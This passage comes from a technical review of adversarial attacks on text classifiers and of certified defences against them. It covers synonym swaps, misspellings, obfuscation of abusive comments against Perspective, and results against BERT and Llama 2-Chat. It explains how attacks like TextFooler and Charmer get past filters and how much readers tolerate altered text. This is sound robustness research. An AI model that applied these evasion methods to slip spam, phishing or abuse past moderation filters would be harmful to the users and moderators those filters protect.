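| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
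| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |

BAE and CLARE use language models to choose replacement words. People found the resulting reviews less suspicious than those from most other attacks, but correctly identified whether the reviewer had liked the film or business only 55.4% of the time, which is close to guessing between two labels. Fluent replacements can therefore be the worst choice for an attacker who needs to preserve the meaning.

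Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people mislabeled 28.1% of altered reviews overall and 11.2% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the error rate on altered reviews. For four of the nine attacks, including TextFooler, the difference from the originals was not statistically significant.

The suspicion rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary reading. Participants learned about computer-altered text from the questionnaire and were asked to look for it. The phishing study had also primed its participants. The questionnaire gave equal weight to small and large changes, up to 40% of the words, and suspicion grew with the number of words changed. Even so, participants who suspected a review found only 45% of its altered words.

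About 86% of TextFooler's successful attacks keep their label, and about 4% keep their meaning at every swap. Both studies examined only texts that had already fooled a classifier, so it is reasonable to multiply these shares by the raw success rate. On short film reviews, where the raw rate is 86.6%, the valid success rate would be about 74% if validity means keeping the label and 3.5% if it means keeping the meaning at every swap. These figures are rough because the studies used different texts and models, but the choice of definition affects the result far more than those differences do.

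### A benchmark that discarded nine examples in ten

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used human judgement to build a benchmark, AdvGLUE, rather than to criticize attacks. AdvGLUE applies 14 attack methods to five language tasks, including classifying sentiment and judging whether two questions have the same meaning. Some methods replace words, while others add typing errors or rewrite whole sentences.

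Software first kept only examples that fooled all three of the models used to build the benchmark, and discarded word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. People then labelled the remaining examples, and at least four of five annotators chose the original label for only about 10% of them.

This rule is stricter than it may look. If readers independently give the right label 72% of the time, the average for altered reviews in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, at least four out of five will be right only 57% of the time. That is still far above 10%. AdvGLUE's tasks are harder than sorting reviews, and its first filter may have lowered the pass rate further, because a text that three models all label differently from the original is more likely to have changed in meaning.

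The surviving examples were still difficult for models. ELECTRA, a language model, scored 93.16 on the original tasks and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. So the models had weaknesses that people did not share. But Wang and colleagues had selected the examples because they fooled similar models, so the drop does not show how often an attacker would succeed.

### Who has to be fooled

Most of these studies assume that a good attack goes unnoticed. Yangyi Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that attacks in realistic settings often don't need to. For example, someone who receives a spam advertisement never sees the spammer's original wording, so they can't compare the two. They need to understand what is for sale and where to buy it, which they can do even if the English is clumsy.

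Grammatical errors may not make a text look computer-altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people judged 73.0% of altered reviews to be computer-altered when they saw no grammatical errors in them, but only 44.6% when they saw some. People were much more suspicious of unclear texts, suspecting 86.8% of the least clear and 25.5% of the clearest.

Dyrmishi and colleagues agree that the altered text must keep its message, since hate speech that nobody finds hateful has failed as an attack. But they object to dropping the requirement that it look natural, because a phishing email with odd vocabulary puts the reader on guard. Each side is right about its own example, and Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the criteria should depend on the threat.

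For spam and abuse, the evaluation should require only that readers understand the altered message, and should test this by asking them what it offers or whether it is insulting. Requiring the message to be grammatical, to avoid suspicion or to change only a few words excludes attacks that would work, and so overstates the classifier's robustness. Limiting attackers to a list of approved synonyms has the same effect, because a spammer can also misspell words or rewrite the whole message. For abuse, the evaluation should also check that the altered comment is still abusive, because a filter is correct to pass a comment that a milder word has made mild.

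Phishing and fake news also have to be believed, so the test should include non-suspicion, preferably judged by readers who have not been told to look for altered text. A plagiarist needs to keep the original meaning and use correct grammar, as Morris and colleagues point out, but a limit on changed words would make no sense because the purpose is to change them. Someone who shares an illegal copy of a book doesn't need to hide the changes or polish the text, because the readers know that the file has been altered and don't mind as long as they can read the book.

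The strict requirement that every swap preserve the meaning is better suited to testing whether a model understands what it reads than to testing security. If a swap changes the meaning, a changed answer may be correct. Most of the evidence on these attacks comes from film reviews, business reviews and news topics, where understanding is usually the more natural thing to test, because few people need to get a film review past a classifier. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* therefore recommends testing attacks on security tasks and starting from what real attackers want, and it provides a collection of security datasets for this.

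## Defences that assume a fixed list of synonyms

A classifier meant to resist synonym substitution must handle every combination of swaps. If each word in a ten-word sentence has eight substitutes, each position has nine options, so the sentence has $9^{10}$ versions, or about 3.5 billion. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that film reviews in the IMDB collection had a median of $10^{31}$ versions. An attack cannot try that many, and a training set can include only a tiny fraction of them.

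Some defences come with a robustness certificate that covers every version of a text. Most of these certificates depend on knowing in advance which substitutes the attacker may use.

### Bounding every version at once

Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace each word with one of up to eight near neighbours in a word embedding that pushes antonyms apart. They use a language model to rule out swaps that make the text much less likely. They also compare every swap with the original text and allow only one swap per word, which prevents the gradual drift that Hauser and colleagues found in TextFooler.

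Interval bound propagation replaces each word's list of substitutes with a box. For each number in the word's vector, the box runs from the smallest to the largest value among the word and its substitutes. Suppose a one-word review says "good", the list allows "great" and "fine", and the vectors are (0.7, 0.4) for "good", (0.9, 0.2) for "great" and (0.3, 0.1) for "fine". The first number then ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 and the second from 0.1 to 0.4.

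If the classifier's score is $2a - b$ and a positive score means a positive review, the lowest score anywhere in the box is

$$2(0.3) - 0.4 = 0.2.$$

This proves that no listed swap can make the review negative. The bound is looser than necessary, because the lowest-scoring real word, "fine", scores 0.5. The box also contains the point (0.3, 0.4), which doesn't correspond to any word.

In a larger network, each layer calculates its output ranges from those of the layer before. A ten-word sentence needs ten boxes instead of 3.5 billion tests. The certified PDF detectors used the same kind of calculation.

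An ordinary network's bounds are usually too loose to prove anything, so Jia and colleagues train the network to tighten them. If $f$ is the ordinary loss on a text and $u$ is the upper bound on the loss over all its versions, training minimizes

$$(1-\kappa)\,f + \kappa\,u,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the weight of the worst case. The boxes start small and grow to full size during training. The table gives results for a convolutional network on 1,000 film reviews.

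| Training | Accuracy under a genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered copies added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| On the interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The attack can miss errors and the bounds can be too pessimistic, so true accuracy against the listed swaps lies between the two figures. For the last network, the figures differ by less than one percentage point. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours. But accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

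The bounds also get looser with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) could not get a usable bound for BERT, which is much deeper.

### Voting over random substitutions

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this problem by treating the classifier as a black box. Like the malware detector that votes on files with randomly deleted bytes, it classifies many random variants of a text and returns the most common answer. It makes each variant by replacing every word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words that includes the original word.

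Suppose an attacker changes "film" to "movie". SAFER now draws its random replacements from the set for "movie", but if the two sets share 99 of their 100 words, the draws hardly change. Let $q_i$ be the smallest such overlap between word $i$ and any of its listed synonyms. If the attacker may change every word, no class's share of the vote can move by more than

$$q_X = 1 - \prod_i q_i.$$

In the worst case, the winner's vote share falls by $q_X$ and the runner-up's rises by $q_X$, so SAFER certifies the prediction if the winner leads by more than $2q_X$. For ten words with 99% overlap each, the lead must exceed 19 percentage points. At 95% overlap it must exceed 80 points, and at 90% no lead is large enough. Words without listed synonyms have 100% overlap and don't increase the required lead. Since SAFER estimates the votes from a sample, the guarantee holds at a chosen level of statistical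 confidence.

With BERT, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. Ordinary BERT classified 91% of reviews correctly without an attack and 20.1% under TextFooler. On Amazon reviews, SAFER's certified accuracy was much lower, at 24.92% for a convolutional network, but interval bounds gave only 14.00%.

Larger replacement sets overlap more but damage the text more. On IMDB, a convolutional network with sets of 20 words had 88.47% ordinary accuracy and 65.58% certified accuracy. With 100 words the figures were 88.09% and 81.16%, and with 1,000 they fell to 67.54% and 65.13%.

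Ye and colleagues also measured 79.74% certified accuracy for the interval method on IMDB, compared with 74.2% in the original study. They built their synonym list by a different rule, accepting any word above a similarity threshold, which may explain part of the gap.

### When the attacker has another list

Both certificates cover only swaps on the defender's list. Ye and colleagues left attacks from outside the list to future work. In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) call it unrealistic to assume that attackers use the defender's list, because a defender cannot control which words an attacker uses. BERT-Attack, for example, generates its candidate words during the attack, so nobody can list them beforehand.

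In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured how much this assumption matters. They first built the attacker's synonym list from the embedding that separates opposites and the defender's from an ordinary embedding, then repeated the test with the defender given the attacker's list. The table shows accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack. DNE and ASCC are uncertified defences that train on points between a word's vector and those of its synonyms.

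| Defence | Same list as the attacker | Different list |
|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | – | 19.1% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |

Each defence lost more than half of its advantage over undefended BERT when the attacker's synonym list differed from the defender's, even though the lists overlapped considerably. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. These figures do not show what share of the attacker's synonyms the defender had missed, which would be more useful to know.

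On IMDB, SAFER with a different list scored 39.5% under TextFooler, far below its certified accuracy of 87.35%. The certificate never covered those swaps, so this result does not contradict it. The two tests also used different versions of SAFER. For the TextFooler test, Li and colleagues averaged the classifier's scores over only 16 variants instead of counting votes, so the list probably explains only part of the difference.

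### Common rules for the attacks

Developers had tested their defences against attacks with different limits, which made the published scores hard to compare. Li and colleagues set the same four limits for every attack:

- The altered text must score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original.
- Each word may have at most 50 candidate replacements.
- The attack may change at most 30% of the words in a news story, or 10% in the much longer film reviews.
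- The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words.

These limits make the comparison fairer but do not describe a real attacker. Li and colleagues chose the number of candidates and the share of words an attack could change by watching how the attacks' success changed, without asking readers which texts kept their meaning. They limited that share partly because defences could hardly resist attacks that changed more words. Chiang and Lee found that sentence similarity is also a weak filter.

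FreeLB++, the defence that did best overall, uses no synonym list and has no certificate. It trains on shifted word vectors that need not match any word. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 51.5% on AG News and 45.3% on IMDB, and its accuracy on unattacked text was slightly better than that of undefended BERT. FreeLB++ was Li and colleagues' own proposal. Zeng and colleagues' RanMASK beat it on AG News under BERT-Attack, 49.5% to 41.8%.

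The benchmark also showed that voting can inflate a defence's measured robustness. On AG News, SAFER scored 78.6% under TextFooler when it counted votes and 31.8% when it averaged the classifier's scores. SAFER's votes are often almost unanimous, so a single swap leaves the confidence that guides TextFooler's search unchanged. The search then stops, though a better one may still find errors. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the scores in tests. Zeng and colleagues agree, but expect voting to help in deployed systems, where it would obstruct real attackers in the same way.

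### Hiding words instead of replacing them

RanMASK hides a random selection of words, has the classifier label what remains, and takes a vote over many such copies. If all the altered words are hidden, the copy is the same as one made from the original text. This is true whether the attacker replaces a word with a synonym, an unrelated word or a misspelling, so RanMASK doesn't need a list of synonyms.

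Suppose a text has $h$ words, each copy shows $k$ of them, and the attacker changes $d$. The chance that a copy shows at least one altered word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \bigg/ \binom{h}{k}.$$

If $p$ is the share of the original's copies that get the correct label, RanMASK certifies the prediction when

$$p - \beta\Delta > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of copies that get the correct label, counting only copies of the original text that show at least one position the attacker changes. An average AG News story has 43 words. With 90% of them hidden, a copy shows four, so if the attacker changes five words, there is a 40% chance that the copy shows at least one of them. Even with the safest choice, $\beta = 1$, the prediction is secure if more than 90.2% of the copies get the correct label.

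Zeng and colleagues instead set $\beta$ equal to $p$, because they had found the two values nearly equal for randomly chosen positions. This lowers the requirement to 83.6%. But an attacker picks the most informative words, and copies that show those words are probably easier than average to label correctly. Because $\beta$ would then be larger than $p$ and the method would certify more than it should, the published certificates are closer to estimates than to proofs.

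Under those conditions, RanMASK certified more than half of the AG News stories against any change to five words. Its accuracy on unaltered stories was 91.1%, compared with 96.2% when it hid only 40% of the words. For short film reviews, the corresponding limit was two words, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 83.3%. Hiding 90% of the words in these reviews cut accuracy to 49.6%, no better than guessing, because a review's verdict often depends on one or two words, which were usually hidden.

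SAFER's certificate lets the attacker change every word but only to listed synonyms, whereas RanMASK's allows any replacement but only for a few words. Neither covers all the changes the other does. RanMASK needs no list, but in Li and colleagues' test on IMDB it scored 22.0% under TextFooler, well below SAFER with the wrong list. Three of the researchers worked on both RanMASK and the benchmark, so the benchmark's ban on shared lists did not come from neutral parties, though this result went against their own method.

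### Swaps that should change the answer

A synonym list can also allow substitutions that change the meaning. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives the example of "the whole race of human kind", where a synonym attack might replace "race" with "competition". A certificate built on a list with that pair covers the altered phrase, although it means something else. It does not cover "all of humanity", which keeps the meaning but has fewer words.

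Allowing too many changes does more harm for text than for malware. If a listed swap changes a text's correct label, a classifier that is correct and certified on the original must mislabel the altered version. RanMASK has the same problem because it certifies against any replacement for a word, including its opposite.

Embeddings that separate opposites make a single swap less likely to replace a word with its opposite, but a chain of synonyms can still connect the two. Jia and colleagues considered treating all words linked by such chains as identical and found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would fall into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". SAFER also builds its replacement sets from these chains, but keeps only the words most similar to the original.

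Chen and colleagues tested whether training on synonyms makes a model ignore differences in meaning. They used a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One attack replaced words with synonyms to change the model's answer. The other replaced a single word with its opposite and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. These are the results for BERT.

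| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Opposite-word attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T (adversarial training) | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced training | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER's training protected best against synonym attacks, partly because it used the attacker's synonym list, but it made the model miss more reversals of meaning. For RoBERTa, a related model, the success rate of the opposite-word attack rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. BERT's ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem. A2T did not have this side effect on BERT, which suggests that the cause is SAFER's training method rather than adversarial training in general.

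Balanced training also trains the model on opposites, teaching it to keep them apart from the original. It greatly reduced missed reversals but lost much of SAFER's protection against synonyms. The figures for opposites are approximate because Chen and colleagues assumed that an opposite changes the correct answer, which they acknowledge is not always true.

### Certificates for large language models

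Voting certificates extend to large language models more easily than interval bounds do, because they need only the model's answers. But SAFER and RanMASK also train the classifier on altered texts, which someone who can only query a commercial model cannot do. *CluCERT* (2025) aims to certify a given language model against word substitutions. It still relies on a list the defender chooses, combining a dictionary database, neighbours in an embedding and specialist vocabularies. A larger list leaves out fewer real synonyms, but it may also include more words that change the meaning.

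The number of queries is a practical obstacle. *CluCERT* generates 1,000 altered versions of each input, and Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 masked copies to certify one text. If every copy needs its own call to the model, certifying a million comments would take at least a billion calls.

Masking has spread to other tasks, and *RobustMask* (2025) applies it to models that rank search results. Masking still lowers accuracy on ordinary text. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), which proposes a competing defence, found that RanMASK lost more of this accuracy than other methods and needed careful tuning of how many words to hide.

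*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) continue to study single-word swaps, and *S-GBT* again seeks certificates against them. A spammer can also ask a language model to rewrite a whole message, which no list of single-word substitutes covers, because the result may share few words with the original and have a different length.

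## Misspellings and character edits in laboratory tests

Unlike a synonym, a misspelling keeps the word and relies on the reader to recognize it, so a list of synonyms doesn't help against it. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) point out that spammers have used misspellings for years. But most laboratory tests use film reviews, news stories and translation.

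### One letter, a different input

One film review that Pruthi and colleagues attacked contains the phrase "relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". Changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" made a classifier label the review negative.

A classifier that works on whole words looks each word up in a fixed vocabulary. "Beuatiful" isn't there, so the classifier receives a marker for unknown words and loses the clearest sign that the critic liked the film. BERT and most later language models break unfamiliar words into shorter pieces, called tokens. A common word like "beautiful" is usually a single token, but the misspelling might become "be", "uat" and "iful", a sequence that was rare in the model's training data.

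Splitting words into pieces gave the attacker more inputs to try, even though part of a misspelled word survives. If the first and last letters stay fixed, there are 6 ways to misspell "beautiful" by swapping neighbouring letters, 7 by dropping a letter and 201 by adding one. A whole-word classifier receives the same unknown-word marker for nearly all of these 214 spellings, while a classifier that uses letters or pieces can receive a different input each time, any of which might cause an error. With one edit per review, a whole-word network's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, and that of a similar network that read single letters fell from 70.3% to 32.6%.

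### How attacks choose an edit

Pruthi and colleagues allowed character swaps, drops, additions and replacements with a neighbouring key. Additions did the most damage and swaps the least, which is consistent with additions offering the most possible edits and swaps the fewest. Their attack first tries every permitted single edit. If none works, it keeps the most damaging one and tries adding each possible second edit to it.

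That takes a long time on a long text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how three well-known attacks avoid it. HotFlip uses the model's gradient to estimate which characters matter most, so it needs white-box access and a model that reads individual characters. DeepWordBug ranks the words by importance and puts a random typing error in the top ones. TextBugger also finds the important words first, but it draws a random sample of possible errors and keeps the most damaging one. Neither DeepWordBug nor TextBugger ranks the words again after an edit, although the edit may have changed which word matters next.

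These shortcuts make a model look stronger. On AG News, DeepWordBug misled BERT on 60.51% of stories and TextBugger on 50.85%, while the search by Pruthi and colleagues misled it on 90.02%. That search took about 49 seconds per story, compared with less than two seconds for the other attacks.

### People's errors and a program's errors

Artificial typing errors are easy to generate. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested whether training on them also prepares a model for the mistakes people make, using translation into English from French, German and Czech. They collected real errors from Wikipedia's edit history and language learners' writing, then replaced each word that had a recorded error with its misspelled form. This changed about 40% of the words in the German test. For the artificial versions, they swapped letters,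 scrambled the letters within words or replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key.

The table gives results for one German system in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation.

| Training text | Clean test | Swapped letters | Keyboard slips | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Swapped letters | 32.66 | 34.76 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
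| Keyboard slips | 32.87 | 10.13 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural errors | 25.79 | 8.20 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Mix of scrambled words, keyboard slips and natural errors | 31.29 | 30.93 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Training on one kind of error solved the problem for that kind but barely helped with the others. Training on artificial errors did not change the score on natural ones, and training on natural errors made the system slightly worse at handling keyboard slips. Only training on the mixture gave good results on every kind of error.

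The score of 34.59 on natural errors probably overstates how well the method works. The German collection covered only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 errors each, so the training and test data shared many misspellings, as Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge. A system that has memorized those misspellings may still fail on new ones.

They also examined about 40 of the German errors. Roughly a third were phonetic spellings, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were missing letters. Their artificial errors included neither kind, so the failure may be due more to those particular errors than to artificial errors in general. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) supports this reading. Training on its mixture of four artificial errors, which included added letters, recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU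 score lost to natural errors. The same training had no significant effect on MTNT, a separate collection of noisy text.

All of these are honest mistakes. Spellings that people invent to get past a filter may differ from them again.

### Recognizing the word before classifying it

A spell checker is the obvious defence. Belinkov and Bisk ran Google's spell checker on text with natural errors before translating it. The German translation score rose from 18.6 to 25.0, still far below the 38.7 for clean text. The Czech score fell slightly, because the checker often suggested many forms of a word and Belinkov and Bisk accepted the first.

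Pruthi and colleagues trained their own word recognizer and placed it in front of the classifier. Their attacker may edit only the inner letters of a word, and may not edit common function words or words shorter than four letters. They based these limits on reading research, including a 1976 thesis by Graham Rawlinson, which found that people can read words with jumbled inner letters if the first and last stay in place. Belinkov and Bisk, drawing on the same field, found no evidence that the outer letters must stay in place, and they cite an experiment in which jumbled text slowed reading by only 11%.

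The recognizer represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. It uses the surrounding words to predict the intended word from a vocabulary of 10,000. When it predicts "unknown", the system can leave the word as typed, use a second recognizer with a larger vocabulary, or substitute a neutral word, "a".

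These are BERT's accuracies on film reviews when the attacker may use any of the four edit types.

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Existing spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recognizer, unknown words left as typed | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recognizer with a second recognizer | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
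| Recognizer, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Two character edits lowered undefended BERT's accuracy to well below the 50% expected from guessing. Adversarial training hardly helped, because its benefit did not carry over to new words. The last version of the recognizer recovered most of the lost accuracy, and there was no loss when the attack used only swaps.

The version with a second recognizer was the most accurate, getting 6.9% of words wrong. The version that substitutes "a" got 10.6% wrong but was a better defence, because an attacker can steer the second recognizer towards many different words, while "a" turns many misspellings into the same input. Pruthi and colleagues call this property sensitivity and found that it usually mattered more than the error rate. However, the substitution cut ordinary accuracy from 89% to 84% on a task of judging whether two sentences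 mean the same thing, because it also erased correctly spelled names.

Readers could still identify the critic's opinion in 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled a classifier, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. The sample is small, but the result is far better than those for most synonym attacks. A single edit misled BERT on about 49% of the reviews it had classified correctly. If 96% of those kept their sentiment, the valid success rate was about 47%, so the raw figure only slightly overstates the attack's success.

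### One code for many spellings

The accuracies above depend on how well the attack searched, and its search for a second edit was not exhaustive. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, designed a defence that makes an exhaustive search possible. It replaces each word with a code before the sentence is passed to BERT, and words share a code if people could confuse their misspellings.

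For example, "aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt", so the safest choice is to give both words the same code. But "at" also shares a misspelling with "abet", and similar links add "about" and "abrupt" until the classifier can't tell any of the five apart, a problem that chains in synonym lists also cause. A second version of the encoding therefore gives common words such as "at" and "about" separate codes, although some misspellings of a rare word like "abet" will then get the wrong code. A misspelling that could belong to several words takes the code of the most common one.

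The guarantee covers an attacker who edits each word in a sentence at most once, by adding, dropping or replacing a letter or by swapping two neighbouring letters, while leaving the first and last letters in place. "The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions. Most of them share the same few codings, and for 66% of film reviews every version has the same coding. Jones and colleagues can therefore run BERT on each distinct coding and check whether any permitted misspelling changes the answer. The result is the exact robust accuracy for this set of edits, rather than an upper or lower bound.

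Averaged over six language tasks, the second version of the encoding classified 76.1% of clean examples correctly and 71.3% correctly under every permitted misspelling. Ordinary BERT scored 86.2% on clean text but 6.6% under a limited search for bad misspellings. BERT with the recognizer from Pruthi and colleagues in front of it scored 78.2% on clean text and 35.3% under the search. The encoding's ten-point loss on clean text is considerable, and its guaranteed accuracy on one task with two possible answers was 49.8%, no better than guessing.

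### What happened when the limits came off

That guarantee doesn't cover a second edit to the same word or a change to its first letter. Abad Rocamora and colleagues built an attack, Charmer, that can make both. It first tests each position in the text, including the gaps between letters, to find where a change disrupts the classifier most. It then tries deletion and every available character at the 20 best positions, keeps the most damaging edit, and repeats the process. In most tests, it may make up to ten edits. Its characters come from the test data, so it mostly can't use look-alike or invisible characters.

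Charmer succeeded every time against undefended BERT on film reviews, with an average of 1.47 edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues then ran it against both defences under the earlier limits on the attacker, and removed those limits one at a time. The table gives raw success rates.

| Limits on the attacker | Word recognizer | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Words under four letters may change | 74.61% | 0.96% |
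| The same word may change twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| The last letter may change | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| The first letter may change | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Characters other than lowercase letters allowed | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| No limits | 100% | 100% |

The recognizer did badly even under the old limits, probably because Charmer could make more than the two edits allowed in the original test. The encodings held up almost perfectly under those limits, as their guarantee implies, but collapsed once the attacker could make edits the guarantee doesn't cover. Putting a digit or punctuation mark inside a word probably works so well because the result matches no permitted misspelling. The encoding then treats the word as unknown, so the attacker can blank out any word in the review.

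A spammer can easily type a digit in the middle of a word or misspell its first letter, and many readers would still understand the word. The limits therefore excluded part of the reachable set $R$, and the 0.96% success rate made the defence look stronger than it was.

The ban on editing short words did serve a purpose, however, because changing "not" to "now" takes one letter and can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that an attacker may change the meaning of one word if the sentence as a whole keeps its meaning. This is reasonable for a long review but risky for a short one. They measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which Chiang and Lee had found unreliable for judging meaning, so people need to read the edited sentences before the reported 100% can be accepted as a valid success rate.

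Training on Charmer's edits helped more than the adversarial training that Pruthi and colleagues had tried. It cut the success rate of one-edit attacks from 64.02% to 20.34%, but also lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 92.43% to 87.20%. TextFooler's success rate stayed at about 95%.

### Certificates for a number of edits

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "Hello" and "Helo" are one edit apart. "Hello" and "Haloo" are two apart, because "e" becomes "a" and the second "l" becomes "o". A certificate for distance 2 covers any one or two such edits, at any position and with any characters from the chosen alphabet.

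Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, obtain such certificates by limiting how far one edit can move the classifier's scores. If the correct class leads by $g$ and a single edit can reduce the lead by at most $G$, the certificate covers

$$k^* = \left\lfloor \frac{g}{G} \right\rfloor$$

edits. With a lead of 2.7 and a maximum loss of 1 per edit, the answer is safe for two edits. The calculation, called LipsLev, takes about a hundredth of a second or less. Checking every text one edit away took about 29 seconds per story for one AG News model, since a single story can have more than 85,000 of them.

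That model classified 74.80% of stories correctly. LipsLev certified 38.80% at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. The exhaustive check showed that 62.07% were safe at distance 1, so LipsLev failed to certify more than a third of the safe stories. On short film reviews, none of the models had a certified accuracy above 2% at distance 2. The method works only for small networks that read one character at a time. It doesn't cover models like BERT, partly because a tokenizer can turn one changed letter into several changed tokens.

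*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extends the random-deletion method from malware to text and counts edits in whole words. Its certificates cover RoBERTa at a 95% confidence level. Misspelling a word counts as one edit, however many letters change. Splitting a word with a space counts as two, a replacement and an insertion, whereas RanMASK's certificates don't cover insertions. On a collection of spam and ordinary email, the median certificate covered six word edits, and accuracy was 97.81%, compared with 98.02% without the defence. That would stop an attacker who makes one or two careful changes. But the messages average 228 words, and a spammer could misspell seven of them, which is more than the median certificate covers.

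### Does distance track readability?

Morris and colleagues proposed a small edit distance to keep character attacks unnoticeable, and later attacks adopted it. But edit distance is a poor measure of whether people can read the result. Levenshtein distance has no swap operation, so "beuatiful" is two edits from "beautiful", even though readers often overlook swapped letters. Changing "not" to "now" takes only one edit and can reverse the meaning. A certificate for distance 1 therefore covers that change but not the swap in "beuatiful".

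The gap between human readers and translation systems widens in longer passages. Belinkov and Bisk quote a popular internet text about scrambled words that ends "the frist and lsat ltteer be at the rghit pclae". Those ten words are ten edits from the correct version, but most English speakers can read them easily. A native German speaker who had never seen the text translated a German version without trouble, while the translation systems produced nonsense.

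A low edit distance limits how much of a text can change, so it may be a fair proxy for readability when the text is long and the edits avoid short words. The human check by Pruthi and colleagues supports this use for attacks of that kind. For spam or abuse, a limit of two or three changed letters excludes messages that people would still understand. For phishing, however, the study of altered web pages found that people more often spotted pages with added typing errors.

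### Newer language models

Large language models read misspelled text much better than the systems in these early tests. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), reviewing earlier work, concludes that GPT-4 was the most resistant of the models tested and came close to human ability. But a model that resists random errors may still be vulnerable to errors chosen by an attacker. A faster version of Charmer misled the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on 95.47% of film reviews, with an average of 2.55 edits. TextFooler misled it on 85.79% and changed about 21 characters per review.

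Both models date from 2023, so neither result shows how the strongest models of 2026 would perform against an attack like Charmer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) cites evidence that a few typing errors can substantially reduce a language model's performance on reasoning tasks, and notes that most such studies use English. Japanese and Chinese writers usually type through software that converts their keystrokes into characters. One wrong key can therefore produce a different word made of correctly formed characters, and counting changed letters is a poor way to measure that kind of mistake.

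## Obfuscated text as people write it

Someone who posts abuse or spam wants people to understand the message and a filter not to detect it. Readers tolerate heavy changes to text, such as dots inside words, digits in place of letters and spellings that only make sense when read aloud. A real abuser can therefore alter a message much more than many laboratory tests allow, since those tests permit only one or two carefully chosen typing errors.

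### Nine comments and a toxicity scorer

Perspective is a service from Jigsaw, a Google company, that scores how toxic a comment is. Its models were trained on comments rated by panels of ten people. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested it in February 2017, soon after its launch. They took nine offensive comments from the samples on Perspective's website and altered the offensive words by hand, adding a dot or spaces, doubling a letter or swapping two. The originals scored 79% to 91%, and the altered versions 2% to 20%. "It's stupid and wrong" fell from 89% to 17% when "stupid" was changed to "stuipd".

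People can still read these comments, so the attack is realizable. It is less clear how often it would have worked, because Hosseini and colleagues tried different edits until the score fell, and they found that Perspective was fairly robust to random ones.

They also added "not" to the same nine comments. No score fell by more than 15 points, and "It's not stupid and wrong" still got 83%. Both failures suggest that the score depended mostly on individual words. Perspective gave most misspelled or random words a score of 34%, so misspelling an insult replaced strong evidence with weak evidence.

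An edit that worked in one comment usually worked in others, so attackers could build a dictionary of working spellings. This weakens one of the countermeasures that Hosseini and colleagues suggest, temporarily blocking users who repeatedly fail the filter. Blocking stops people who search by trial and error but does little against someone who copies a spelling that already works.

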